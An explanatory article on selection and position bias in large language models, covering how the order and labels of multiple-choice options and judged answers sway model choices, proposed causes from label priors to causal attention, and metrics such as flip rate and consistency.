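# Selection and position bias in large language models: how it is reduced and how the reduction is tested

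## What are selection bias and position bias?

In research on large language models, selection bias is a systematic change in a model's choice among options when only their order or labels change. Position bias is the part that comes from an option's place in the list, and label bias is the part that comes from the symbol in front of it, such as "A". (In statistics, selection bias refers to unrepresentative samples.) In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two chatbots had answered an open-ended question better. With GPT-3.5's answer first, GPT-4 called it more detailed and superior to the answer of Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. After the researchers swapped the two answers, GPT-4 chose Vicuna's.

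In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had a judge model compare Vicuna-13B's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, showing it each pair in both orders. The prompt told the judge to make sure that order did not affect its judgment. Swapping the order still changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 questions, and ChatGPT's on 66. GPT-4 tended to favor the answer shown first, and ChatGPT the one shown second. GPT-4 gave Vicuna the win on 51.3% of questions when Vicuna's answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second; for ChatGPT the figures were 2.5% and 82.5%. Order mattered much less when one answer was plainly better. When Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, GPT-4's verdict changed on only 4 of the 80 questions.

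Newer judges still show the effect. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, found that the open models Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-Large gave the same verdict after the order was swapped on only 59.5% to 71% of pairs, depending on the model and the quality being judged.

### How a model picks an option

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a multiple-choice test, the software gives the model the question, the lettered options and usually the word "Answer:" at the end. It then compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) call this method symbol scoring and explain that the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely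 used open testing library, uses it. In hybrid scoring, the software also gives the model all the options, but compares the probabilities of the full option texts, with a correction for length. In cloze scoring, it gives the model the question with one option at a time, so the options are not listed in any order.

Some commercial services return only text, so Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, took the first token gpt-3.5-turbo wrote as its answer. Newer reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they give a letter, so a program has to find the letter in the text.

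The prompt may also open with solved questions, called few-shot examples. Five is a common number; a zero-shot test has none. The examples can introduce their own bias. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a test called NonsenseQA from 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random options and an arbitrary "correct" one. Nobody can know the answers, so a model should score about 25%. But when the researchers moved the correct answer from position to position in the examples and the test question together, some models reached median scores above 95%. The reasoning of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, explicitly referred to the answers to the example questions. Picking up a pattern from the prompt is different from having a standing preference for a position or letter, which is a good reason to study that preference without examples.

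An LLM judge has a similar task with longer options. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues describe three ways to use one: it can compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie, score a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. Order becomes a problem when two answers appear in the same prompt. The template that Wang and colleagues tested gives the question, then the response of "Assistant 1", then that of "Assistant 2", and asks for a score from 1 to 10 for each, with the higher score winning. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats both multiple choice and pairwise judging as a choice from a closed set of labels, with four candidates in multiple choice and two in pairwise judging.

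### A failure of invariance

What a reliable chooser should have, and a biased one lacks, is invariance: the choice should stay the same under changes that leave the content alone. He, Zheng and Han (2026), in *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models*, a preprint without peer review, build their definition on this idea. In symbols, let x be a question with its options, τ a reordering or relabelling of those options, and z(x) the content that the model picks. Invariance requires that

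z(τ(x)) = z(x) for every τ.

The comparison is between the contents of the chosen options, not their letters. If the right answer moves from A to C, a model that chose it the first time must reply "C" the second time to give the same answer. A model that replies "A" both times has chosen two different answers.

The definition also needs the word "systematic", because a model that guesses at random would break the equation too. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tests models on the American law-school admission test, shuffling the options changed frontier models' results on 0.5% to 6.2% of items and small models' results on 25% to 30%. The paper attributes the small models' changes to randomness because they gained about as many right answers as they lost. But a model with a fixed preference for D would also gain and lose equally if the shuffle moved right answers into slot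 D as often as out of it. The distribution of chosen letters is stronger evidence of randomness, and the paper reports no significant departure from an even spread.

### Telling position from label

In an ordinary multiple-choice list, each letter has a fixed position, with A always first and D always last. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about scientific literature. On 50 test questions, the system chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, though the right answers were probably spread about evenly. Its accuracy of 84% did not reveal this imbalance. With only a single ordering of the options, we can't tell whether the model favors the letter D or the last position.

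Three controlled changes can separate a preference for a label from a preference for a position. A tester can change only the labels and leave the contents in place, change only the order so that each option keeps its letter as it moves, or move the contents under a fixed A, B, C, D, which changes both the label and the position of each option. The third change is what most people mean by shuffling. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines all three by reversal, but any other rearrangement, such as a rotation, works on the same principle. The table applies the changes to an invented question and shows how two crudely biased models would answer, one that always chooses the first option and one that always chooses the letter A.

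| Version | What the model reads | Always first place | Always letter A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Paris, B. Lyon, C. Nice, D. Lille | Paris | Paris |
| Labels only | D. Paris, C. Lyon, B. Nice, A. Lille | Paris | Lille |
| Order only | D. Lille, C. Nice, B. Lyon, A. Paris | Lille | Paris |
| Both | A. Lille, B. Nice, C. Lyon, D. Paris | Lille | Lille |

An ordinary shuffle of the answer options reveals bias both in a model that prefers a particular letter and in one that prefers a particular position, but it doesn't show which preference a model has. Changing only the labels reveals a preference for a letter, and changing only the order reveals a preference for a position.

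Wei and colleagues tested all three changes on six models and six benchmarks, without few-shot examples. PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 were more sensitive to order than to labels in 17 of 18 cases. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, PaLM 2 changed its answer on 5.0% of questions when only the labels moved and on 14.4% when only the order changed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3.5 changed 31.0% of its answers when only the order changed and 28.8% when both changed, which suggests that its preferences for positions and for letters partly cancelled out. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

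Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, who introduced the term "selection bias" for a preference among option letters, had concluded the opposite, that the letters were mainly responsible. When they removed the letters and had gpt-3.5-turbo write out its chosen option, most of the model's uneven treatment of the four options on MMLU disappeared. But they measured how unevenly errors fell across the options, while the other study counted changed answers, including random changes. Removing the letters also changes the task. Later evidence is mixed but points more to position than to letters. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which showed models the options of legal questions without the questions, found a bias that was "positional first and token-dependent second".

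When a model judges two answers, the names given to the assistants can bias its choice, as option letters can in multiple-choice questions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had three models judge pairs of very similar answers, then repeated the test with the assistants renamed. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0% of cases under the default names. After the renaming, it favoured the first answer in 11.2% of cases and the second in 28.7%. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a bias toward the name "Assistant A". GPT-4's results barely changed with the new names, so its preference for the first answer does appear to be position bias.

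A model can also choose consistently when labels and order change together, yet still be sensitive to a change in either one alone. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to choose the same content when both changed, then tested the effect of each separately. On PreferenceBench, a set of answer pairs for judges, the model gave the same verdict in 87.2% of cases when both changed, 62.8% when only the labels changed and 66.9% when only the order changed. On JudgeBench, a harder set, its verdict stayed the same in 79.0% of cases when only the labels changed, but in 45.5% when only the order changed. So anyone claiming that a model is free of selection bias needs to say whether the testers changed the labels, the order or both.

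"Position bias" can also refer to the effect of where evidence appears in a long document. Liu and colleagues described this effect in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They moved the document that held the answer to different places among irrelevant documents. As *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) summarises the result, accuracy was worst with the answer in the middle and better near the beginning or the end. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to inputs of 128,000 tokens and found a different pattern. Models mostly favoured the most recent text, and often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. He and colleagues count this effect as a form of selection bias, but it concerns what a model retrieves from a text, not which of several options it picks. From here on, "position" means the position of an option.

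### What it does to benchmark scores

Developers and buyers compare models by their scores on tests such as MMLU, so a score that depends on the layout of the options is a practical problem. Two studies from 2024 measured how much the layout changes scores.

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, tested ten open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They made two new versions of MMLU by shuffling the answer texts while keeping the labels A to D in place, and included five examples in the prompt. Every model's score fell. Llama-3-70B-Instruct fell from 80.3 to 75.3, a relative drop of 6.2%, and Falcon-40B-Instruct fell from 54.7 to 39.8, a drop of 27.2%. Scores fell more in problem-solving subjects such as mathematics, where Gemma-7B-Instruct's dropped by 42.9%.

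The second number in each pair is the share of questions that the model got right in both the original and a shuffled version, averaged over the two shuffles. It is easy to mistake for accuracy on the shuffled test, but it can never exceed the original score. Suppose a model knows half the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Its accuracy is 62.5% in any order, but it is right both times on only about 53.1% of questions, a relative drop of 15% without any preference for a position. The metric excludes lucky guesses, as intended, but the drops therefore mix luck with bias. Gupta and colleagues also found that more than 95% of the original MMLU lists its options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Shuffling destroys that order, which may make a question harder to read for reasons that have little to do with position bias.

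Alzahrani and colleagues tested whether such changes alter models' leaderboard rankings. They compared 11 models and found shifts of up to eight places when they replaced the option letters with rare symbols, put every correct answer in the same position, or switched the scoring method. Other edits, such as deleting the subject's name from the instructions, had little effect on the rankings.

The shuffling experiment used three MMLU subjects, whose questions were first checked by hand because an option like "Both A and B" makes no sense once the other options move. Five of the 11 models changed rank. Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth, and Llama-2-13B-chat rose from ninth to fifth. Some of these changes are probably noise, because many of the models were only a few percentage points apart, and a score near 40% on about 300 questions (100 per subject) has a standard error of almost three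 points.

When the correct answer was always in the same slot, Llama-2-7B's score on the full test of 14,042 questions changed by more than noise can explain. It scored 41.8% on the original test, 66.4% with every correct answer at A, and 23.4% with every correct answer at D. The highest of these scores is slightly above the 65.4% that Llama-2-70B, a model ten times larger, scored on the original test. These swings show how strong the model's preference is, but not how wrong published scores were, because no real benchmark puts all its correct answers in one slot. An ordinary shuffle of the options gives a fairer estimate of the effect on a leaderboard, which is mostly to make comparisons between models with similar scores less reliable.

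These biases affect more than scores, because developers also use judges' verdicts as training data. *JudgeLM* (2023) trained a smaller judge model using GPT-4's judgments as the correct answers. Other developers turn pairwise verdicts into reward signals, the numbers used to train a model to favour some of its answers over others. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), many of them run the judge in both orders to make those signals more accurate. Otherwise, a judge that favours the first answer will sometimes reward an answer for its position. If the order is random, this makes the training data noisier. If one source of answers always comes first, the trained model learns to prefer that source regardless of quality. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues warn that errors of this kind "may be further amplified" in data construction and alignment training, though they present this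 as a risk, not a measured effect.

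## Why do language models prefer some positions and labels?

Researchers have proposed several causes of selection bias: a built-in preference for certain labels, the way the network processes a sequence, uncertainty about the answer, a weak link between a letter and its option, and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More than one can affect the same model. Some would create a preference for a letter or position, while others would only affect how often an existing preference changes the answer.

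### Label priors

If a model gives the letter A a higher probability than D before taking the content of the options into account, it will choose A on some questions where another answer is correct. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues looked for such priors in 20 models on the benchmarks MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning questions with five options). For each letter, they computed the recall, which is the share of questions with that correct letter that the model answered correctly. An unbiased model should have about the same recall for every letter, so they measured bias by the standard deviation of the recalls, RStd.

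Zheng, Zhou and colleagues then changed the format in two ways. In one version they shuffled the letters, so that a list might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. In the other they removed the letters and scored the model on the option text it chose. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, RStd was 5.5 percentage points in the normal format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the bias, because if position had caused it, shuffling the letters should have evened out the recalls and removing them should have changed little.

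The evidence is weaker across all 20 models. Removing the letters lowered average RStd on MMLU from about 12.4 to 6.0, so roughly half of the unevenness remained. For Llama-2-13B, RStd rose from 7.5 to 9.6. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues suggest that preferences for letters and for positions may partly cancel out in such models, and they describe the position preference as varying irregularly with the model and the task. Some of the remaining unevenness could also come from the scoring. Without letters, the software scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of whole option texts, and average accuracy on MMLU fell by 2.1 points.

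Some models do have label priors, but where these come from is much less clear. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions letter frequency as a possible source, since "A" might occur more often in English text than "D". The same study found that some models avoided D, but its test moved letter and position together, so it couldn't separate their effects.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found no consistent pattern of preference among the different sizes of Llama, which shared their training data, so letter frequency in that data probably doesn't fully explain the preferences. Models also don't always lean towards A. Falcon-40B scored highest on MMLU when the correct answer was always C, and its instruction-tuned version scored highest when it was always D. The researchers suspect a complicated interaction between training data, model size and training settings,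 but they didn't test this. They found that a model's preferences are fairly similar across subjects. Llama-30B, for example, leaned towards A and B on all three benchmarks they used.

### Causal attention and positional encoding

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information between tokens. The model computes a score for each pair of tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one for each token, and combines the vectors in those proportions. In most current language models, attention is causal, which means that each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. This restriction, called the causal mask, prevents the model from using later tokens while it learns to predict the next one.

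In a list of four options, the network therefore processes A with only the question and instructions available, B with A available as well, and D with all the other options available. An option's vectors depend on its position, even if the training data never favoured any position. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) reports a sign of this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The vectors at the first option's letter were distinct from those at the other letters, possibly because the network has nothing to compare the first option with yet. The last option is also unusual, because it is closest to the point where the model gives its answer.

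The mask also has a cumulative effect. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) treats the mask as a graph in which information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. An early token can affect the end of the text both directly and through every token in between.

A text of three tokens shows this. Suppose each token attends equally to itself and to everything before it. After one layer, the last token's vector contains one third of each token. The second layer averages the three vectors again. The first token makes up all of the first vector, half of the second and a third of the last, so its share of the last token's new vector rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or about 61%. The table continues the calculation, and its right-hand column adds residual connections, a feature of real networks discussed below.

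| Layers | Attention alone: first, middle, last token | Half of each vector carried over: first, middle, last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the middle column. Let p_t(j) be the share of token j in the information that a later token has gathered at depth t. In a network made only of causal attention layers, p_t(1) approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. For every other token,

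p_t(j) ≤ C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t,

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.05, this upper limit shrinks by 5% per layer for the second token and by 45% per layer for the tenth. The result holds whatever the text is about, as long as the network's weights stay within certain bounds.

Positional encoding, which gives the network information about the order of tokens or the distance between them, has the opposite effect. ALiBi, a simple scheme, lowers the attention score by a fixed amount for each token of distance, so the weight on earlier tokens falls exponentially. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on their position. Wu and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, RoPE has a similar but much weaker effect.

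Within one layer, then, these encodings favour recent tokens, while the effect of the mask builds up across layers. For ALiBi, the influence of a token x places back is, up to constant factors,

N(t, x) · e^(−mx), with N(t, x) = (t + x)! / (t! x!).

N counts the routes by which information can travel x places through the layers, and the second factor is the penalty for distance. The product is largest at about x = t / (e^m − 1). With m = 0.5, the most influential token is about 15 places back after 10 layers and 31 places back after 20. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the text, and a steeper penalty moves it towards the end.

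In real models, the first token doesn't take over completely, although the theorem for attention alone predicts that it would. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this with residual connections. Each layer adds its result to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so the token keeps part of its own content, which favours recent tokens. In the right-hand column of the table, the middle token has the smallest share after two and three layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their calculations with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The profiles were broad and often U-shaped. The average distance between their calculations and the measurements was 0.09, where zero is a perfect match, compared with 0.62 for attention alone.

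This is good evidence that the start and end of a text tend to have more influence than the middle, but weaker evidence about multiple-choice answers. The first token of a prompt usually belongs to the instructions, not to option A, and short options sit close together. A wrong option with a lot of influence might also be easier to reject, so influence doesn't necessarily mean preference. And the shared design can't explain why GPT-4 favoured the first of two answers and ChatGPT the second.

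Training data could help explain such differences. Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, adding layers shifted the networks towards earlier items with every encoding the team tried. When the match was always first or last during training, networks with positional encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle, a dip that didn't appear with the other training sets. The architecture makes positions distinguishable and gives the network an initial bias, which training can strengthen or redirect.

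### Uncertainty between the top options

A preference for a position matters most when the content gives the model little reason to choose one option over another. Suppose the content favours the first option by 3 to 2, but the model's prior favours the second position by 2 to 1. Multiplying the odds puts the second option ahead by 4 to 3. If the content had favoured the first option by 9 to 1, the same prior would not have changed the answer.

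Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, proposed an explanation of this kind. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, on five sets of questions with three to five options. They used the correct answers to search for the option orders that gave each model its best and worst scores. The gap between those scores ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points. Both extremes came from a test of logical deduction, where GPT-4 scored between 84.2% and 97.3% and InstructGPT between 24.6% and 98.7%, depending on the order.

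An ordinary shuffle would produce much smaller swings. The gap is the share of questions that a model gets right in some orders and wrong in others, so trying more orders can increase it but never reduce it. Even a model that guessed at random would have a gap close to 100 points if enough orders were tried.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that order changes the answer when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options and a preference for certain positions decides between them. They found that order made a larger difference on tests where the models made more errors. More than 60% of the questions on which order affected GPT-4 also affected InstructGPT, and many had two very similar options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive" in a question about goods on sale. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94% of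 the order-sensitive questions. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for other questions, because the models might say yes for nearly all of those too.

Their evidence for the positional half of the conjecture is mixed. They had each model rank the options, then kept only the top two, in their original order. GPT-4's accuracy on CommonsenseQA barely changed, from 84.3% to 84.2%, even though its top two included the correct answer 95.1% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign of positional bias, but a model without the knowledge to choose between the two would produce the same result.

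A better test was to move each model's top two choices around. Placing them at opposite ends of the list had the largest effect. On five-option questions, GPT-4 was most likely to pick its top choice when that option was at A and its second choice was at E, while InstructGPT was most likely to do so when the positions were reversed. Changing only these placements reproduced 62.9% of GPT-4's gap on CommonsenseQA and 71.7% of InstructGPT's. The strong effect of the two ends fits the U-shaped profiles described above, though the models favoured opposite ends.

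Open models allow a more direct check because researchers can see their probabilities. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues estimated each model's prior and removed it from the output, a method they call PriDe. Most of the answers that changed had low confidence, and the new answer was usually the model's previous second choice. This is partly arithmetic, because removing a moderate prior can only change close decisions. When the researchers averaged over rotated lists instead, some high-confidence answers changed too. Uncertainty therefore makes a model more sensitive to order, but order can matter even when the model appears confident.

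Results from newer models mostly fit this account. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed every correct MMLU answer at A, then at B, C and D, and recorded the difference between the best and worst scores. An instruction to think step by step cut the difference from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6. Reasoning may help because the model works out the answer before it has to choose a letter. In the tests by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, the same instruction helped the older gpt-3.5-turbo only a little, lowering its RStd from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and leaving it almost unchanged on ARC-Challenge.

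Even with step-by-step reasoning, the difference that Li and colleagues measured for Qwen3-30B was 3.4 points in English and 27.5 in Japanese, as expected if the model were less confident in its Japanese answers. Larger models generally showed smaller differences, but there were exceptions. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B's difference was 12.1 points, almost twice that of Qwen3-8B.

Uncertainty explains when a preference affects the answer, but not how the preference arose. In *Order Matters*, a summary of their study for Megagon Labs, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka write that finding the root cause will require a thorough look at the training data.

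### Weak binding between letter and content

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to identify the right option and match it to its letter. Researchers call the second task symbol binding. A model that does this poorly may identify the right option and still give the wrong letter.

*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) proposes that weak symbol binding is a reason for selection bias in models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. It tests this by comparing fine-tuned models to see whether those with better binding have less bias. Such a correlation would support the idea but couldn't show that weak binding causes the bias, because the same training might improve binding and reduce bias separately.

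Wong and colleagues looked for the two tasks inside the network. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the winning option from a model's internal vectors at different points in the prompt. In the middle layers, the probes could already identify the winner right after the last option. To test whether this signal represented a letter or an option, the researchers shuffled the letters, left the options in place and reran the same probes. The probes at the end of the list still identified the winning option's place but not its new letter. In the late layers near the answer, the probes predicted the letter but not the place.

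These models therefore seem to choose the content first and attach a letter to it later. At that second stage, a preference for a letter could override a correct choice. Nowak and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-3-12B reasoned to the right answer on a science question but then gave the wrong letter. When it had to write out the option instead, its answer matched its reasoning. One example can't show how common this is, and Wong and colleagues used easy questions on which the models usually attached the right letter.

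Weak binding also makes the experiment that removed the letters harder to interpret. Without letters, a model has nothing to bind, so the bias should shrink whether it came from a label prior or from weak binding. Weak binding alone would probably scatter errors across the letters, and it can produce a systematic preference for C only if the model also leans towards C for another reason.

### Does post-training amplify the bias?

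Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. This second phase, post-training, could teach a model to favour certain letters or positions if the training examples or rewards favour them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues report results for four models before and after instruction training. The table shows each model's RStd without examples in the prompt, first for the original version and then for the instruction-tuned one.

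| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.0 → 13.5 | 27.4 → 12.4 | 28.4 → 15.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.5 → 14.3 | 6.0 → 13.7 | 10.2 → 9.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.1 → 12.8 | 2.3 → 8.2 | 7.3 → 3.1 |
| Falcon-40B | 6.7 → 12.4 | 6.8 → 11.1 | 15.9 → 6.5 |

After post-training, three of the four models became more biased on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but all four became less biased on CommonsenseQA, so post-training doesn't always amplify the bias. The comparison can't show which part of the training caused these changes.

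Other studies found that further training reduced the bias. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 on American bar exam questions. Llama 2's strong initial preference for C almost disappeared with around 75 to 125 training samples, and Llama 3's preference for D also shrank. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), after initial fine-tuning, a judge model gave higher scores to the second of two responses. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, then reduced this bias, so that the judge preferred the first response close to 50% of the time.

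The rewards themselves could be a source of bias. Developers often guide this kind of training with a reward model, a separate network that scores answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models and suggests that they could pass it on to the models they help train. The paper did not measure whether this happens.

### Questions with no answer

On real questions, it's hard to separate these causes from what a model knows. NonsenseQA, a test by Nowak and colleagues, uses questions made of random words, so knowledge can't help the model answer. Any pattern in the model's choices must come from position, labels, the solved examples in the prompt or some other accidental feature.

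The researchers gave 13 open models five examples with each question. With the "correct" answers in random places, all the models scored around 25%. When the correct answer moved in the examples and the test question together, the pattern in the examples raised every model's average to at least 40%. Replacing the letters with identical dashes lowered the scores somewhat. Keeping the letters but asking for the full text of the option lowered them more, bringing six models close to chance, so the form of the answer mattered more than the labels in the list. With both changes, eight models averaged about 25%, though Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above it.

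A model that always answered "A" would score 25% if the correct answers were spread evenly across four letters, so a score of 25% doesn't prove that a model is neutral. To find a standing preference with nonsense questions, a tester would have to leave out the examples and count how often the model chose each letter.

Examples can have a similar effect on real questions. In the MMLU tests by Li and colleagues, five commonly used examples raised the difference between the best and worst answer positions from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but they lowered it from 7.8 to 3.4 for Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues note that the correct letters in such examples may be unevenly distributed.

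### Which cause predicts which fix?

If a model has a stable label prior, a tester can estimate it from a few questions and remove it from the output probabilities, or avoid it by leaving out the letters. Each letter normally keeps its place in the list, so the estimate also includes any stable position preference, and subtracting it removes both. Leaving out the letters removes only the label prior. If the position preference changes from question to question, the tester needs to average over several orders of the options, or change the attention mask and positional encoding so that the network treats the options as an unordered set.

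If models rely on the order of options when they are uncertain, more capable models and reasoning before the answer should reduce the bias even when nobody is targeting it. Testers could also save computing time by repeating only the close decisions. If the cause is a weak connection between letters and the contents of the options, it should help to train the model to connect them or ask it to write out the option. If post-training causes the bias, developers should balance the order of options in the training data and reward the model for making the same choice in every order. When the bias comes from the examples in a prompt, the simplest fix is to balance them or leave them out.

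A fix can work without revealing the cause of the bias. For example, averaging over all orders cancels a preference for a letter or position, whatever its cause. Subtracting a fixed prior is more informative because it removes only the part of the preference that stays the same from question to question.

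## How is the bias measured?

Testers have to measure the bias before and after a fix to find out whether it works. They need more than one measure, because a model's choices can change when the options are reordered even if it favours no particular position, and consistent choices can still be wrong.

Suppose a judge compares the answers of two chatbots, X and Y, to 100 questions, seeing each pair in both orders. On 70 pairs it prefers the same answer both times, X's on 35 and Y's on 35. On 24 pairs it picks whichever answer comes first, and on 6 it picks whichever comes second. If X's answer had always come first, X would have won 35 + 24 = 59 comparisons. If it had always come second, X would have won 35 + 6 = 41. A second judge also prefers the same answer both times on 70 pairs, but on the other 30 it picks the first answer 15 times and the second 15 times, so X would win the same number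 of comparisons in either position.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers X in both orders | 35 | 35 |
| Prefers Y in both orders | 35 | 35 |
| Picks the first answer both times | 24 | 15 |
| Picks the second answer both times | 6 | 15 |
| X's wins if always shown first | 59 | 50 |
| X's wins if always shown second | 41 | 50 |

With Judge 1, the order of the answers determines which chatbot looks better. Judge 2 is just as unreliable on any single pair, but its changes of verdict cancel out in the total.

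### How often the choice changes

Let z_i(π) be the content that a model chooses on item i when it sees the options in order π. He and colleagues define the flip rate as the share of items on which at least two of the tested orders lead to different choices:

flip rate = (number of items with z_i(π) ≠ z_i(π′) for some tested orders π and π′) / N,

where N is the number of items. Both judges above have a flip rate of 30%.

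The flip rate depends heavily on how many orders the tester tries. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question in 90% of runs and one alternative in the other 10%, at random. Two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but 24 runs will contain at least one disagreement 92% of the time. A flip rate from 24 orders therefore can't be compared with a flip rate from two.

For a judge that sees each pair in both orders, consistency is simply one minus the flip rate, so both judges score 70%. With more options, there are several ways to define it. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues run each four-option question in all 24 orders, find the content that the model chooses most often, and average its share of the choices over all questions:

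consistency = average of n_mode / 24.

A model that changes its answer in just one of the 24 orders has a consistency of 96% on that question, although the question still counts as a flip in the flip rate. A model that always answers "A" scores 25%, because each option is at A in 6 of the 24 orders. A judge that compares two answers and always picks "A" scores 0%. Consistency is therefore on a different scale for multiple-choice models than for judges, and a score of 40% is much worse for a multiple-choice model than it sounds.

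### Which way the changes lean

Directional preference separates Judge 1 from Judge 2. If F is the number of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer both times, and S the number on which it picks the second answer both times, then

directional preference = (F − S) / N.

Judge 1 scores (24 − 6) / 100, or 18 percentage points towards the first answer, and Judge 2 scores zero. If there are no ties, the score also equals the change in X's win rate when X moves from second place to first, which for Judge 1 is 59 − 41 = 18 points.

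Papers express the same idea in other ways. *BayesJudge* (2026) takes only the pairs on which the judge clearly followed one slot and calculates the share that went to each slot, which would be 80% for the first slot with Judge 1. He and colleagues list two unsigned measures, which don't show which slot the judge favours. Position advantage is the absolute difference between X's win rates in the two positions, which is 0.18 for Judge 1. Preference fairness is 1 − 2|w − 0.5|, where w is the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot. Judge 1 chose the first slot in 118 of its 200 verdicts, so w is 0.59 and its fairness is 0.82.

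Like the two invented judges, real results can have similar flip rates but different leans. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which uses language models to replicate political science studies, reports flip rates of 8.8% and 8.5% for a model in two studies. In the first study, the model leaned towards the second statement by 0.036 on a probability scale. In the other, it leaned the opposite way by only 0.003.

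An apparent preference for one position can also arise by chance. If each of Judge 1's 30 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur about once in 700 tests, so the preference is probably real. Smaller tests are often inconclusive. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first response won the majority of verdicts on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. A fair coin would produce a result at least as uneven as GPT-4o-mini's in about 2% of tests, and one at least as uneven as GPT-4.1-mini's in about 46%.

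A tester can also remove the content from the comparison by showing the judge the same answer twice. Any preference must then come from the position or the label. Counting +1 for the first slot, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie gives

signed score = (first − second) / (first + second + ties).

The score runs from −1 to 1. Each item needs only one run, because swapping two identical texts changes nothing. A score of zero can mean either that the judge always declared a tie or that it chose each slot equally often, so the number of ties is needed to distinguish these cases.

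With different answers, two runs are enough to separate the two preferences. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a judge five possible verdicts and converts them to numbers, from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better". Call the verdict in the original order v₁ and the verdict after the swap v₂. A preference for the content changes sign when the answers swap places, while a preference for a slot keeps its sign, so

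content preference q = (v₁ − v₂) / 2, and slot preference b = (v₁ + v₂) / 2.

If the judge gives the verdict "A much better" (+2) and then, with the answers swapped, "B slightly better" (−1), q is 1.5 and b is 0.5. It clearly favors the same answer both times, with a small bonus for whichever comes first. The method assumes that the five verdicts are equally far apart. It can also give wrong values at the ends of the scale, since a judge that has already chosen "much better" can't show a stronger preference.

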